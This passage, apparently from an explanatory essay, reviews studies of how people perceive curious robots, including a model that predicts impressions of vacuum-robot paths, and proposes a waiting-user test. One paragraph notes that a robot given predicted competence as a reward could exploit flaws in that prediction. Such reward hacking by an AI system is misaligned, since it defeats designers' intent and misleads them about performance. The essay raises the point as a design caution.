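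Even so, 14 of the 20 people preferred the curious robot, four preferred the other and two had no preference. They found the curious robot more humanlike and lifelike, but their intelligence ratings for the two robots did not differ significantly. Twenty people are too few to conclude that the intelligence ratings were equal, but the study showed no sign of the large losses seen in the box room and the corridor.

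Much of this curiosity served the task, since somebody who wants mushrooms on a pizza needs to know which container they are in. The robot's instructions also put the person's wishes ahead of curiosity, and it usually said what it was about to do. Most importantly, its questions were part of a conversation. The participants were involved throughout the extra three minutes and had no deadline and nothing else to do, whereas the user in the box room can only wait for an answer. The people who preferred the less curious robot complained that the extra questions were inefficient and distracted from the goal, as one would expect the user in the box room to do.

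The sample was also favourable to the robot. Leusmann and colleagues wanted participants used to technology, so that the novelty of a moving robot wouldn't dominate. Seventeen of the 20 had a master's degree or a doctorate, and half had interacted with robots more than seven times. People who find a robot interesting in itself may be unusually tolerant of its questions.

In other settings where people welcomed curiosity, nobody was in a hurry either. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Jessy Ceha and colleagues (2019) in which adults played an educational game with a robot. The adults recognised the robot's curiosity when it showed interest in new information and described itself as curious. Leusmann and colleagues add that robots like this have made their human partners more curious about the task. Making people curious is part of the purpose of a lesson. The interaction in the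 simulated camera shop, where visitors preferred the curious shopkeeper, was also a conversation.

Weatherwax cites a study of a robot that gave advice on recycling, in which curious behaviour made people more engaged but reduced their trust. Weatherwax also describes how hospital staff responded to ordinary delivery robots, which were not curious. Staff on a maternity ward welcomed theirs, but staff in a trauma unit, where work is more urgent, treated the same kind of robot as a nuisance, sabotaged it and shut it in cupboards. A curious robot could likewise do well in one department and fail in another where staff have less time.

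These studies are hard to compare because researchers have measured curiosity in different ways. Walker and colleagues put together 12 word pairs for their questionnaire. In *You're delaying my task?!*, Carter, Hiatt and Rosenthal (2022) used 20 questions to study how the order of a robot's tasks and its motive affect people's view of it. Leusmann, Villa and colleagues (2025) tried to provide a common measure in *Developing and Validating the Perceived System Curiosity Scale (PSC)*. They gathered 831 possible questions, mostly from earlier questionnaires, merged the duplicates and asked experts to discard the less relevant ones. They then used tests with several hundred people to reduce the list to 12. The scale has separate scores for exploring, investigating and taking an interest in people.

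These separate scores help to explain the kitchen results, because the two robots there differed most clearly in social curiosity and least in exploration. When explaining what made a robot seem curious, 90 per cent of participants mentioned social behaviour, such as asking their name. A robot that silently checks other boxes shows no such behaviour. People may call either kind of robot curious, but those who enjoy being asked about their favourite toppings may not enjoy waiting while a robot inspects the shelves.

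The papers also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because Honda's research institutes funded the box-room and corridor experiments and employ some of the researchers behind the kitchen study and the scale.

### Predicting the impression

Designers could avoid some of this testing if they could predict people's impressions, as value iteration predicts the robot's route. Walker, Mavrogiannis and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in *Influencing Behavioral Attributions to Robot Motion During Task Execution* (2021). Viewers watched from above as the robot responded to a request to clean the bedroom. The researchers collected 671 sets of ratings for 126 paths and found that the ratings could be reduced to three qualities, which they called competence, curiosity and "brokenness". Brokenness covers words such as lost, clumsy and confused.

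They described each path by 11 features, including how much of the room it covered, how often it went over the same spot and how often it made a U-shaped turn. A group of small neural networks learned to predict ratings from these features. Viewers often disagreed about the same path, so the networks predicted the whole spread of ratings, not just the average.

The researchers then ran the model in reverse, searching for a path that would give a chosen impression:

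$$\xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(\xi)\,\|\,\mathcal N(1.5,\,0.3^2)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\xi)\le w$$

Here $\xi$ is a path and $f(\xi)$ is the predicted spread of ratings for one quality, on a scale from about −3 to 3. The target is a narrow bell curve around 1.5, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the divergence used earlier for information gain, measures how far the prediction is from that target. $C(\xi)$ is the path's cleaning cost. The limit $w$ was 1, 2, 4 or 12 times the cost of the best cleaning path, and a higher limit let the robot clean less efficiently to make the intended impression.

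In a test with 144 people, the predictions were fairly accurate. On average, the model gave the ratings people chose about 13 times the probability that a blind guess would have given them, though a blind guess is a low standard. The model did almost as well in a version of the house with a bedroom twice the size. The researchers also compared the predicted and actual spreads of ratings for 24 combinations of path and house, and found a significant difference in only one. But each comparison involved only 24 viewers, too few to detect anything but a large error.

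The designed paths were much less successful. If the method worked, ratings of the intended quality would rise as the cost limit was relaxed. The table gives the correlation between the two, where 1 would mean they always rise together.

| Quality the path was meant to show | Original house | Changed house |
|---|---|---|
| Brokenness | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Curiosity | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Competence | −0.26 | −0.18 |

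Designing for brokenness worked. Designing for curiosity had no significant effect on the ratings, and designing for competence made the robot look less competent.

On the paths meant to look competent, the robot covered the bedroom repeatedly and then moved into the rest of the house. A few viewers were impressed that it had cleaned more than it was asked to, but most thought it was lost. Fewer people appreciated the extra work than the model had predicted. Users of the box-checking robot might disagree in the same way about whether a full tour of the room looks competent or lost.

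The paths meant to look curious went back over the same areas, made hook-shaped turns and ran into spots with vases on them. The model had predicted only a small change in the ratings. But when viewers had to pick the most curious of the four robots, most chose one of the two with the loosest limits. People can notice a difference between two robots side by side even when it is too small to affect how they rate either one.

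A model that predicts ratings well can still be a poor guide to design, because the search picks the path with the best predicted rating. A path can have a good predicted rating because people would like it or because the model is wrong about it, and a wider search has more chances to find such an error. The competence results fit this explanation. For the path chosen at the loosest limit, the model assigned people's actual ratings only about half the probability that it assigned to their ratings of the lowest-cost path.

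An agent that exploits a flaw in its reward does much the same thing. If a designer added predicted competence to the box-checking robot's reward, the robot could therefore exploit that prediction too. It would be safer to use the prediction model to reject plans that it predicts people will see as broken, since that was the quality it predicted best, and to ask people about the rest.

Impressions can also depend on events not covered by any reward. One participant in the kitchen study thought the supposedly less curious robot was the more curious one. In that session, that robot could not reach several objects and kept asking for help, and the requests sounded like curiosity.

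### A test with somebody waiting

None of these experiments measured how people react when a box-checking robot is late with an answer they need, which is what the robot's designer most needs to know. A small in-person test could measure this. Each participant packs orders at the table and can't finish one until the robot has reported what is in a box. Paying people per completed order would give them a reason to care about delays. Some participants should also have other work to do while the robot is away, because busy people may not notice a delay that would annoy someone who is just waiting.

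Researchers can take the delays from the calculated plans. In the room with detours of 1 to 7 steps, a direct trip takes 30 seconds if each step takes 5 seconds. Looking into the two nearest extra boxes adds 15 seconds, looking into the four nearest adds 50, and looking into all seven adds 140.

The test also needs trips on which an obvious outside cause, such as a trolley blocking the aisle, makes the robot as late as exploring does. Suppose people rate a prompt robot 4.3 for competence, a robot held up by a trolley 4.0 and an equally late robot that looked into other boxes 3.5 (these numbers are invented). The delay then accounts for 0.3 points of the 0.8-point loss and the choice to explore for 0.5. A shorter detour could reduce both parts, whereas a better explanation would probably reduce mainly the second. The corridor videos could not separate the two. Participants have to be able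 to see the trolley, because otherwise they could mistake the hold-up for a fault in the robot, and the two effects would again be mixed.

For each detour length, the robot should say nothing about the detour on some trips, report what it found on others, and explain why it took the detour on the rest. The explanation must match the reward the robot is running on. Each report should name the requested box first, and participants should then write down which box the answer was about. Anyone who writes down the wrong box has been misled by the detour, even if they rate the robot highly.

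The number of people needed for the test depends on the smallest loss in competence that matters. In the first box-room experiment, the effect of an extra stop on competence varied from person to person with a standard deviation of about 0.83. If the new test has similar variation and everyone tries both versions, it needs about 60 people for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.3. With 20 people, it would reliably detect only losses of about half a point or more. Having each person meet just one version is closer to ordinary use, but it requires about 125 people per version.

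The designer should decide what counts as failure before seeing any results, because a low score is easy to explain away after spending months building the robot. The thresholds below are examples.

| What to measure | Result that would count against the design |
|---|---|
| Competence, compared with an equally late robot that made no detour | Lower by 0.3 or more on the five-point scale |
| Confidence in the report | More than 1 person in 20 names the wrong box or gets up to check |
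| Descriptions in people's own words | "Broken", "lost" or "disobedient" come up more often than for the direct robot |
| Choice of setting for the next trip | Most people turn the detours off |

A high curiosity score can't make up for any of these unless the robot's purpose is to look curious. In the corridor experiment, the robot that circled the box twice scored 5.67 out of 7 for curiosity, but it was the least competent of all when on duty.

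The test should run for at least a week with the same people, because their opinions of the robot's behaviour may change. On the first day, a tour of the room only makes people wait longer. By the fourth, the robot may be answering some requests from the table because it already knows what is in the box, so the benefit seen in the second box-room experiment would occur regularly. But a detour that people find charming on Monday may irritate them by Thursday. The test should collect ratings after individual trips and record each person's total waiting time.
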